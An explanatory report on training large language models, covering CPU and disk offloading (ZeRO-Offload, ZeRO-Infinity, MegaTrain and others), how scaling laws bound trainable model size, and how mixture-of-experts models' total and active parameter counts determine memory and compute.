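Offloading loses its advantage when there are enough GPUs. Ren and colleagues trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 to 128 V100s. On 16 or fewer, the model fit in memory only with offloading. On 32, offloading was slightly faster because it left room for larger batches. On 64 and 128, ZeRO alone was faster because it could use batches of about the same size as offloading could, without sending data to the CPU.

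### ZeRO-Infinity and the 32-trillion-parameter test

Under ZeRO-Offload, every GPU still has to hold all the 16-bit parameters, unless tensor parallelism divides them. ZeRO-Infinity removes this limit by building on the third stage of ZeRO, which also divides the parameters among GPUs, and it can keep any part of the model state in CPU memory or on disk. A GPU then needs room only for the layer it is working on. In the largest models, even a single matrix may not fit. At a width of 65,536, the biggest matrix and its gradients take nearly 70 GB. The software therefore cuts such a matrix into tiles and processes them in turn.

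To make up for slow disks, ZeRO-Infinity reads through many links at once. It splits each matrix into slices stored separately for each GPU. Each GPU fetches its own slice, and the GPUs then exchange slices over their fast connections. A single link carries about 12 GB per second, but the 16 GPUs of a DGX-2 can together read 48 GB per second from CPU memory or 25 GB per second from disk, and each additional server adds the same amount. While the GPUs compute one layer, the software gathers the slices of the next layer, copies those of the second layer ahead from CPU memory, and reads those of the third layer ahead from disk.

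Transfers of the optimizer state are harder to overlap with computation. When the state is on disk, the CPU has to read all of it and write it back at every update, after the backward pass has finished. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes per parameter in each direction, because they include a 32-bit copy of the gradient. Disk offloading therefore moves 32 bytes per parameter, compared with 4 for ZeRO-Offload.

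The largest test in the ZeRO-Infinity paper used a model of 32 trillion parameters on 512 V100s in 32 servers. That is roughly fifty times the size that tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together could fit on the same GPUs, about 650 billion parameters. Almost all the extra room came from disk. The model state takes 640 TB at the paper's count of 20 bytes per parameter, which again includes the extra copy of the gradient. The 32 servers had 16 TB of GPU memory, 48 TB of CPU memory and 896 TB of disk.

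Rajbhandari and colleagues reported speeds only for models of up to 20 trillion parameters. At 500 billion parameters, ZeRO-Infinity was about as fast as the older methods. Each GPU performed 43 trillion operations per second with a 10-trillion-parameter model and 34 trillion with a 20-trillion-parameter one. They attributed the drop to small batches. The servers stored activations in CPU memory, which had room for only 1.25 passages per GPU at 20 trillion parameters.

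The 512 GPUs processed about 655,000 tokens per step, so these figures imply that one step with 20 trillion parameters would take about 100 minutes. Moving the optimizer state to and from disk would take roughly 13 of those minutes, if writing is as fast as reading.

The test measured what size of model would fit in memory and how fast it ran. Rajbhandari and colleagues report no step count, run length or loss for the 32-trillion-parameter model, and no model trained to completion with ZeRO-Infinity. They also write that training models of this size in a reasonable time would still take far more computing power.

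Their results on a single DGX-2 server have more practical value. The server could hold a trillion-parameter model, and for models of up to 100 billion parameters, each GPU sustained over 40 trillion operations per second. By their estimate, a team could fine-tune GPT-3 on one such server, where the older methods needed more than eight just to hold the model.

### Disk offloading on newer GPUs

GPUs have since become much faster, so slow storage now slows training by a larger factor. Maurya and colleagues timed a 20-billion-parameter model on four of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A step took 0.4 seconds without offloading, 3.7 seconds with the optimizer state in CPU memory and 67 seconds with it on disk. The disks could write 5.3 GB per second, so just writing back 240 GB of optimizer state would take 45 seconds. The gap is especially large with small batches, and their standard setting was one passage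 of 2,048 tokens per GPU.

Their system, MLP-Offload, makes disk offloading up to 2.5 times as fast as DeepSpeed's version. It stores part of the state on the cluster's shared file system, which usually has spare capacity during training, so it reads from two places at once. It also reverses the update order at every step, starting with the pieces still in CPU memory from the previous step. The largest model had 280 billion parameters and ran on 32 A100s. These were also timing tests, and the ones on a single server lasted ten steps each.

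Maurya and colleagues argue that slow training on a few GPUs can still save money. They cite a 70-billion-parameter model that needs about 80 A100s without offloading and takes 24 seconds per step. With MLP-Offload, 8 A100s took 4.8 times as long per step, using about half the GPU time. They do not state how much text the 80 GPUs processed per step. Larger clusters usually process more, and if this one did, the saving per token would be smaller or might disappear.

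### Faster links and larger CPU memories

A faster link reduces the number of tokens needed to hide a transfer. Nvidia's GH200 puts a GPU and a CPU in one package, with a link of 900 GB per second in both directions combined, compared with 32 GB per second for the V100s in a DGX-2. The link is about 28 times as fast and the GPU about eight times as fast, so by the formula above the GH200 needs about a quarter as many tokens per step.

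Software written for slow links makes poor use of faster ones. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperOffload* that a GH200's GPU sat idle for 40% to 50% of each step under ZeRO-Offload. Much of the idle time came from gradient clipping, a safeguard that scales down all the gradients when their combined size is too large. The CPU can't check the combined size until the last gradient arrives, so the whole update is delayed until then.

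SuperOffload starts the update before checking whether the gradients need clipping. If they do, it undoes the update and repeats it with clipped gradients, which is rarely necessary after the start of training. Unlike the delayed update, this method gives the same result as ordinary training. SuperOffload also leaves the last few groups of parameters to the GPU, which can update them while the CPU finishes the rest. Lian and colleagues found it faster to send gradients as 32-bit numbers, even though this doubled the traffic, because converting them on the CPU took longer than the extra transfer.

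With these changes, one GH200 could train a model with 25 billion parameters, about seven times the limit without offloading. SuperOffload was on average twice as fast as ZeRO-Offload. On models small enough to train without offloading, it was up to 67% faster than PyTorch using the GPU alone, partly because the CPU did the updates during the backward pass and partly because the freed memory made recomputation unnecessary. In a forecast, this speedup counts as higher utilization, but Lian and colleagues measured it only on models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

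Yuan and colleagues moved the entire model state into CPU memory. Their system, MegaTrain, copies one layer at a time to the GPU and discards it after use. It copies the next layer while the GPU is still working on the current one. Without that overlap, speed fell from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

CPU memory now limits model size. MegaTrain keeps no separate 32-bit copy of the parameters, so it stores 12 bytes per parameter, and a model with 120 billion parameters needs 1.44 TB. The largest model that Yuan and colleagues trained on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of CPU memory was a mixture-of-experts model of that size. Their largest dense model had 72 billion parameters.

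Large batches keep the GPU busy. On a GH200, MegaTrain processed a batch of 158 passages of about a thousand tokens each in 27 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. In each step, the parameters cross the link between CPU memory and the GPU three times and the gradients cross it once, for a total of about 61 GB. Even an ordinary link at 26 GB per second would transfer this much data in less than 3 seconds.

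MegaTrain also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory, at 341 tokens per second, or about 29 million tokens a day. This is enough for many fine-tuning jobs, but training on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would take 28 years at that speed. To check that MegaTrain trains models correctly, Yuan and colleagues used it to fine-tune models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 276,500 maths problems. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 33% to 89%, within a tenth of a percentage point of the result with other training software.

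MemFerry, a system described in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of the copying by letting the GPU compute some layers directly from CPU memory while it copies others. This suits layers with many parameters and little arithmetic, such as the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. MemFerry was on average 1.32 times as fast as DeepSpeed's ZeRO-Offload, and at best 1.68 times as fast. A variant that writes gradients straight to CPU memory could train models 1.52 times as large.

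Yao and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters. On their V100, ordinary ZeRO-Offload ran out of memory above 2.4 billion parameters, while Ren and colleagues had reached 13 billion on the same type of GPU. The two groups used different models, and some of the later tests used passages of up to 4,096 tokens, which may explain part of the gap. The largest model that fits in one test is therefore a poor guide to what will fit in another job.

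### Who uses offloading

Most users of offloading are adapting an existing model or have few GPUs. Lian and colleagues describe teams that extend a model's context length or train it to follow instructions, often with far fewer GPUs than its original developers had. Yuan and colleagues cite a survey of 167 American universities in which only two averaged more than one H100 per student. Maurya and colleagues point out that researchers on shared supercomputers may prefer a slow run on a few GPUs to a long wait for many.

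Large pretraining runs use parts of the method, most often to offload activations. Moonshot did this with some of Kimi K2's activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a GPU that saves only the input to each layer does 24 × the model's width in operations for every byte of activations it moves. Batch size does not affect this ratio, because activations and computation both grow with the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with a width of 12,288, the ratio is about 295,000 operations per byte. A V100 doing 70 trillion operations per second would therefore need a link of only 0.24 GB per second to transfer the activations without delaying computation.

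Offloading optimizer state is less useful in large runs, because each GPU already holds little of it. The developers of Motif 3 still offloaded it, and Applied Compute's layout for training Kimi K3 uses the same split as ZeRO-Offload.

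## Checking whether a model that fits can be trained in time

ZeRO-Infinity let 512 V100s hold a model of 32 trillion parameters. The time a cluster needs to train a model of a given size depends on how much text the model needs and how fast the cluster can process it. Estimates of the best amount of text have changed a great deal since 2020.

### How much text a model needs

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling N means halving D. The combination with the lowest loss lies between these extremes.

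In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens to find the best way to divide compute between model size (N) and training data (D). They found that the best N grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best D as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and called for more work on splitting models among GPUs.

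Developers largely followed this advice, training GPT-3 and several larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best combination in three ways. One was to find the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each, which gave curves with a clear minimum. They also fitted a formula to all the results:

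**loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The next term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the last term shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. All three methods showed that N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

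Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it during a run, and the final loss is lowest when the decline ends at the same time as the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and took many of their measurements partway through. Those losses were higher than shorter runs would have reached with schedules ending at those points, which distorted the comparison between size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the schedule hardly mattered, but only for models trained until their loss levelled off. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

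To test the new law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores. This was only one large-scale comparison, but the difference was large and in the predicted direction.

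### Why developers now use more than 20 tokens per parameter

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget. Running the finished model also takes compute, about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has taken as much compute as training it. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore use less compute overall.

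Epoch AI lists 29 tokens per parameter for Llama 2-70B in 2023, 214 for Llama 3-70B in 2024 and 554 for Qwen2.5-32B later that year. The largest dense models are closer to the 2022 ratio, with 38.5 for Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that data per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that small models trained for a long time have a further advantage when a model makes many attempts at each problem, because every attempt adds to the compute needed to run it.

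Researchers also disagree about which ratio gives the lowest loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two other datasets. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) changes the 2022 formula so that extra data makes extra parameters more useful. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the new formula gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, while the 2022 formula, refitted to the same runs, gives about 380. Both figures are long extrapolations, since all of those runs used less than 10^23 FLOP. Twenty is a reasonable starting value, but any conclusion should also hold for quite different ratios.

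### The memory limit and the compute limit

Two simple calculations give the largest dense model that a cluster can hold and the largest it can train in time. The memory limit follows from the 16 bytes that training stores for each parameter:

**memory limit = memory available ÷ 16 bytes**

For the compute limit, 20 tokens per parameter means that D = 20N. Training compute is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so

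**compute limit = √(FLOP available ÷ 120)**

Take 512 V100s with 32 GB each, the cluster in the ZeRO-Infinity tests. Rajbhandari and colleagues reported a sustained speed of 25 petaflops, or 25 × 10^15 operations per second. In 90 days the cluster would perform 1.94 × 10^23 operations, about 60% of GPT-3's training compute. The compute limit is

√(1.94 × 10^23 ÷ 120) = 4.0 × 10^10,

or 40 billion parameters, with about 800 billion training tokens. The memory limit depends on where the software keeps the model state:

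| Location of the model state | Memory limit | Compute limit | Largest model within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy on every GPU | 2 billion | 40 billion | 2 billion |
| Divided among 512 GPUs | 1 trillion | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Divided and offloaded to disk | over 30 trillion | 40 billion | 40 billion |

Dividing the model across GPUs removed the memory limit that was holding developers back. When every GPU held a full copy, the cluster had enough compute to train a model twenty times larger than it could fit in memory. Used alone, ZeRO stage 1 would raise the memory limit to about 8 billion parameters, and stage 2 to about 16 billion. A 40-billion-parameter model also needs its parameters divided, by ZeRO stage 3 or by tensor or pipeline parallelism.

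Offloading to disk then raised the memory limit at least another thirtyfold, but memory was no longer the obstacle to dense pretraining on this cluster. A 40-billion-parameter model has 640 GB of model state, which 20 of the 512 GPUs could hold, so the other 492 are needed for their speed rather than their memory.

The gap between the limits widens as clusters grow. Four times as many GPUs can hold a model four times as large, but in the same time they can train only one twice as large, because the bigger model also needs more text. Extra memory is therefore least useful for dense pretraining on the largest clusters, which train the models that forecasters care about most. (Sparse models need a separate calculation.)

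### Thirty trillion parameters on 512 GPUs

Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed*, the 2021 announcement of the system, describes the ability to train a model with over 30 trillion parameters on these 512 GPUs. If a dense model of that size trained on only the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, it would need

6 × (30 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^9) = 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training a 30-trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 68 years at 25 petaflops. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 600 trillion tokens and 1.08 × 10^29 FLOP, and the run would last about 137,000 years at the same speed.

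In 90 days, the cluster could train this model on only about a billion tokens, or one for every 28,000 parameters. The data term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would be very large, and adding parameters would not reduce it. They made the same point about the much smaller models of their time, suggesting that the race to train larger models was producing models that performed well below what the same compute could achieve.

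Even the trillion-parameter model that fits in the cluster's GPU memory would take too long to train. It would need 2.3 years to train on 300 billion tokens and about 150 years at 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues thought a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice for anyone with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is about 500 times what this cluster performs in 90 days.

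### The ZeRO paper's "compute power gap"

The ZeRO paper (Rajbhandari et al., 2019) described this problem under the heading "Compute Power Gap". Its estimate starts from BERT-Large, which has about 330 million parameters and could be trained in 67 minutes on 1,024 V100s. A trillion-parameter model needs about 3,000 times as much computation to train on the same text, so the same GPUs would take about 140 days (3,000 × 67 minutes).

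They expected training to actually take over a year, because larger models usually train on more text and longer passages. The formula for training compute gives a similar estimate of about 14 months for 1,024 V100s, each performing 49 trillion operations per second, to train a trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens.

Rajbhandari and colleagues concluded that training such a model in a reasonable time would take an exaflop system (10^18 operations per second). At a sustained exaflop, training on 300 billion tokens would take only three weeks. Training on the 20 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 scaling law requires would take almost four years, and finishing in 90 days would take about 15 exaflops. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw that compute would be the obstacle, but the 2022 law makes the shortfall much larger than they thought.

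### One GPU

On a single V100, the limits set by memory and training time are almost equal. At 49 trillion operations per second, the GPU performs 3.8 × 10^20 operations in 90 days, enough to train a model of 1.8 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. Its own memory holds 2 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, or about 1.4 billion in practice. Offloading therefore lets someone pretrain a slightly larger model on one GPU.

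ZeRO-Offload could fit a 13-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, but that is far larger than the GPU could train from scratch in time. Fine-tuning a model of that size is still practical because it takes far less text.

The table below compares pretraining with fine-tuning on 100 million tokens:

| Model and hardware | Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | Pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter |
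|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, one V100 | 2 days | 13 years |
| 32 billion parameters, one GH200 | 21 hours | 16 years |
| 175 billion parameters, 16 V100s | 2 days | 180 years |
| 1 trillion parameters, one V100 | 5 months | 78,000 years |

The GH200 row uses the 250 trillion operations per second that Yuan and colleagues measured with MegaTrain at 32 billion parameters. The row for 16 V100s uses an assumed rate of 40 trillion per GPU, in line with the ZeRO-Infinity tests.

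The last row refers to a claim in Microsoft's announcement that one GPU, using CPU memory and disk, can run a model of over a trillion parameters. The times assume that offloading doesn't slow training, so the real times would be longer. Even with that assumption, a fairly small fine-tuning job on a model of that size would take months, so one GPU is too slow for most purposes even though the model fits.

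Newer hardware has not made offloading more useful for pretraining on one GPU. In 90 days, a GH200 could pretrain a model of about 4 billion parameters, and its 96 GB of GPU memory can hold 6 billion parameters at 16 bytes each.

### How much the assumptions matter

The calculation for 512 GPUs leaves out the memory that activations take up. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that at half a trillion parameters, the saved layer inputs for 32 passages take 0.12 TB on each server of 16 GPUs, or nearly 4 TB across the cluster. The GPUs also need working space to recompute the other activations. In practice, the largest model that fitted on these GPUs without offloading had about 650 billion parameters instead of a trillion, but this is still sixteen times the compute limit.

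The 25 petaflops include repeating the forward pass to recompute activations, so only about three quarters of them count as useful training compute. With this correction, the compute limit falls to 35 billion parameters, and training the 30-trillion-parameter model on GPT-3's data would take 91 years instead of 68.

Communication can only lower the compute limit. The 25 petaflops come from real runs, so they already reflect some of this slowdown, but it could be greater with other batch sizes or networks. When each GPU processes one passage of 1,024 tokens under ZeRO stage 3, moving the parameters and gradients over a 70 GB per second connection takes about as long as the GPU's calculations. If the GPU had to wait for every transfer, it would run at half speed. The compute limit would then fall only from 40 billion parameters to 28 billion, because it grows with the square root of speed.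 At the other extreme, if every V100 ran at its theoretical peak, the limit would be 64 billion.

The number of tokens per parameter makes a larger difference:

| Tokens per parameter | Example | Compute limit | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 250 billion | 130 billion |
| 1.7 | GPT-3 | 140 billion | 240 billion |
| 10 | Low estimate of the best ratio | 57 billion | 570 billion |
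| 20 | Chinchilla | 40 billion | 800 billion |
| 214 | Llama 3-70B | 12 billion | 2.6 trillion |
| 554 | Qwen2.5-32B | 8 billion | 4.2 trillion |

GPU memory would become the obstacle again only if a developer trained a trillion-parameter model on as few as 32 billion tokens, or one token for every 31 parameters. Dense models have moved further from that ratio since 2022, as developers have trained them on more data per parameter.

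A longer run would help somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can get a better result with improved chips and algorithms. Nine months on this cluster would raise the compute limit to about 70 billion parameters.

The 2020 law is the most favourable to large models. For a 90-day run on this cluster, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a recommended size of roughly 220 to 360 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. Someone planning a run in 2021 therefore had good reason to want a model much larger than 40 billion parameters, but a model of the recommended size would still have fitted in the cluster's GPU memory. Under the same law, a run would have to last a century or more for 30 trillion parameters to be the right size. That estimate is well outside the law's range, since Kaplan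 and colleagues expected it to break down at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

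## Counting the parameters and compute of a sparse model

A dense model uses every parameter it stores, so one parameter count is enough to calculate both the memory limit and the compute limit. For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the memory limit depends on the total parameter count and the compute limit depends on the active count. In many recent models the total is 18 to 33 times the active count, so using the wrong one gives a result that is far off.

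### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of a language model consists mainly of attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of a large model's parameters. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts, which are feed-forward networks of the same shape with different parameters.

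Take a layer with 8 experts, of which each token uses 2:

1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, say 4,096 of them. The router multiplies this list by a small matrix and gets 8 scores, one for each expert.
2. The software picks the two experts with the highest scores. Suppose these are expert 3, with a score of 0.6, and expert 6, with 0.2.
3. Experts 3 and 6 each process the token. The other six do no work for it.
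4. The layer scales the two scores so that they add up to 1, multiplies each expert's output by its scaled score, and adds the results.

**layer output = 0.75 × output of expert 3 + 0.25 × output of expert 6**

In the backward pass, this token produces gradients for experts 3 and 6 but not for the other six. The router also gets gradients, because its scores set the weights in the sum. If giving expert 3 more weight would have lowered the loss, the update raises expert 3's score for similar tokens.

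Suppose each expert has 100 million parameters, attention adds 50 million per layer, and the model has 30 such layers. The router's 8 × 4,096 parameters are too few to matter.

- Total parameters: 30 × (8 × 100 + 50) million = 25.5 billion
- Active parameters: 30 × (2 × 100 + 50) million = 7.5 billion

At 16 bytes per parameter, training this model requires 408 GB of model state, as much as a dense model of 25.5 billion parameters. Each token takes 45 billion operations, as in a dense model of 7.5 billion parameters. The total parameter count is 3.4 times the active count, rather than four times, because the experts share the attention parameters and every token uses them. For the same reason, Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model from the French company Mistral AI that also picks 2 of 8 experts, has about 47 billion parameters rather than the 56 billion its name suggests.

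### Fine-grained and shared experts

Most recent models use many small experts. If an engineer splits each of the 8 experts into 8 smaller ones and has the router pick 16 of the 64, the total and active parameter counts stay the same. *MoE Pretraining* (2026) describes small test models built this way, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 experts. Picking 16 of 64 experts gives the router about 490 trillion possible combinations, compared with 28 when it picks 2 of 8. Developers hope this lets each expert specialise more narrowly.

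Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token, so the other experts do not all have to learn the same common patterns. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an SK Telecom model in which each token uses one shared expert and 8 of 256 routed experts.

We can reproduce both parameter counts from the dimensions in that report. An expert of the usual design has three matrices, each 7,168 by 2,048 in this model, for a total of 44 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold 679 billion of the model's 688 billion parameters. Each token uses 9 experts per layer, or about 24 billion parameters. Adding the 9 billion parameters outside the experts gives 33 billion active parameters, which matches SK Telecom's figure.

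The share of experts a model uses for each token can understate the share of parameters it uses. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts, or 1.8%, but 3.7% of its parameters. Based on the dimensions in its model card, the chosen experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The rest belong to attention and other parts that every token uses.

### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. *Motif 3* explains that experts the router favours early get more tokens and stronger gradients, which makes the router favour them even more. The others get too little training and may end up doing nothing. Their parameters still take up memory, so the developer stores a large model but gets the benefit of a smaller one.

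One remedy is to add a penalty to the loss when the router spreads tokens unevenly. Another is to add a bias to each expert's score. After each training step, the software slightly raises the bias of experts that got too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that got too many. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how heavily their outputs are weighted. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) reports training with biases alone, adjusted in steps of 0.0001. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek combined biases with a small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single passage. The first few layers of that model have no learned router, and a fixed rule chooses experts based on which token is being processed.

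Balancing can still fail. Routing collapsed in some layers of Motif 3, and its developers repaired those layers by copying the router from a neighbouring one. Even in a run that stays balanced overall, a single micro-batch can be very uneven. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes tests on a model with 256 routed experts per layer. In one measurement, the busiest expert in the worst-balanced layer received, on average, about seven times its even share of a micro-batch.

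Some training software therefore limits how many tokens an expert accepts. If each of 1,024 tokens goes to 2 of 8 experts, an even split gives every expert 256 tokens. In *MoE Pretraining*, the limit was 1.25 times the even share, which would be 320 tokens here. Tokens for which the expert is the first choice have priority, and tokens over the limit skip that expert.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism, which DeepSeek used for V3 and Moonshot for Kimi K2, stores different experts on different GPUs. With 8 experts on 4 GPUs, each GPU holds two. When a token is routed to experts 3 and 6, its GPU sends the list of numbers representing the token to the GPUs that hold those experts, and they send back the results. All GPUs do this for their own tokens at the same time, so each exchanges data with all the others, a pattern called all-to-all communication. It happens twice per MoE layer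 in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

In A.X K2, one copy of a token is 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits each. Sending 8 copies and getting 8 results back moves 229 KB per layer, or about 27.5 MB per token over 60 layers and the forward and backward passes. SK Telecom planned to train on 8.2 trillion tokens in about 70 days with 512 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, or about 2,650 tokens per second on each GPU. If every copy had to travel to another GPU, each GPU would send about 73 GB per second. The links inside a server can carry many times that, but a typical connection between servers carries about 50 GB per second for each GPU.

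Waiting for this traffic lowers GPU utilization, so developers try to overlap the traffic with computation or reduce it. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 that moves tokens while the GPU is computing. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a layer rearranged so that more computation can run during the exchange. Moonshot shortens the list of numbers representing each token from 7,168 to 3,584 for K3's routed experts, so each copy can be half as large.

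*Memory-Efficient Expert Routing for Distributed MoE Training* (2026) presents RelayMoE, which sends the experts' parameters to the tokens instead of sending the tokens to the experts. All-to-all traffic grows with the number of tokens and the number of experts picked for each, while the size of the experts stays the same, so RelayMoE has an advantage with long passages. Tutel, an older system that sends tokens to experts, ran out of memory in several tests with passages of 65,000 or 98,000 tokens because the GPUs had to store so many copies of the tokens.

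A GPU with a heavily used expert can delay all the others, so load balancing matters here too. For K3, Moonshot developed a training method that gives every GPU the same amount of expert work.

### The training compute of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. With 37 billion active parameters, the training compute was

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

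about ten times as much as for GPT-3. Someone who used the total of 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high.

The GPU time gives an independent check. Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, or about 10^10 GPU-seconds. Dividing the compute by this time gives 330 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, each GPU would have needed about 5,900 trillion operations per second, three times the chip's peak even for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic.

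### Sparse models since 2017

The idea behind these models dates back to at least 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* was published (cited in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017) used layers with thousands of experts to build language models of up to 137 billion parameters. Google's GShard (2020), a translation model that sent each token to two experts, had 600 billion parameters. Google's Switch Transformer (2021) sent each token to only one expert and reached 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, also has 1.6 trillion.

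Most of the figures below for recent models come from their developers. The sources include the LongCat-2.0 model card from the LongCat AI team at the Chinese company Meituan, Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4*, and *Kimi K2*. The last column applies the formula.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
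| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 33 | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | 33 | over 35 trillion | over 1.0 × 10^25 |
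| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | not in the announcement | 6.2 × 10^23 per trillion tokens |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 21 | not in the documentation | 2.9 × 10^23 per trillion tokens |

Total parameters are a poor measure of both training compute and capability, although Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, calls parameters "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities". Kimi K2 has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took about 10% less compute to train. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that before post-training it beat V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. Meta's dense Llama 3.1-405B, trained on 38.5 tokens per parameter, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, about four times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

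When the number of active parameters varies by token, the formula should use the average. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Chat* describes a model with 560 billion total parameters that uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion for each token, depending on the context, and about 27 billion on average. Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens, so its training compute was over 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

When the token count is missing, hardware and training time allow a rough estimate of compute. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* reports using 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months. SK Telecom's plan for A.X K2 implies about 520 trillion useful operations per second on each B200, a similar chip. At that speed, Mistral's GPUs would perform about 10^25 operations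 in 60 days, enough to train on 35 trillion tokens. The real speed could easily have been half or twice that, and the two months may include other stages of training, so the estimate is good only to within a factor of two or three.

Estimating Kimi K3's training compute requires an assumption about the number of training tokens. If Moonshot used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the compute was about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

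### The memory and compute limits of a sparse model

In an MoE model, compute limits the number of active parameters, and memory limits the total. The cluster of 512 V100s could train a model with 40 billion active parameters in 90 days at 20 tokens per parameter. If the model had 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, it would store 1.3 trillion. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have similar ratios of total to active parameters.

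At 16 bytes per parameter, the model state takes about 21 TB, but the GPUs have only 16 TB in total. In practice the shortfall is larger, because the biggest model that ran on these GPUs without offloading had about 650 billion parameters. With 32 total parameters for each active one, a model of that size has only 20 billion active parameters, half as many as the cluster has enough compute to train.

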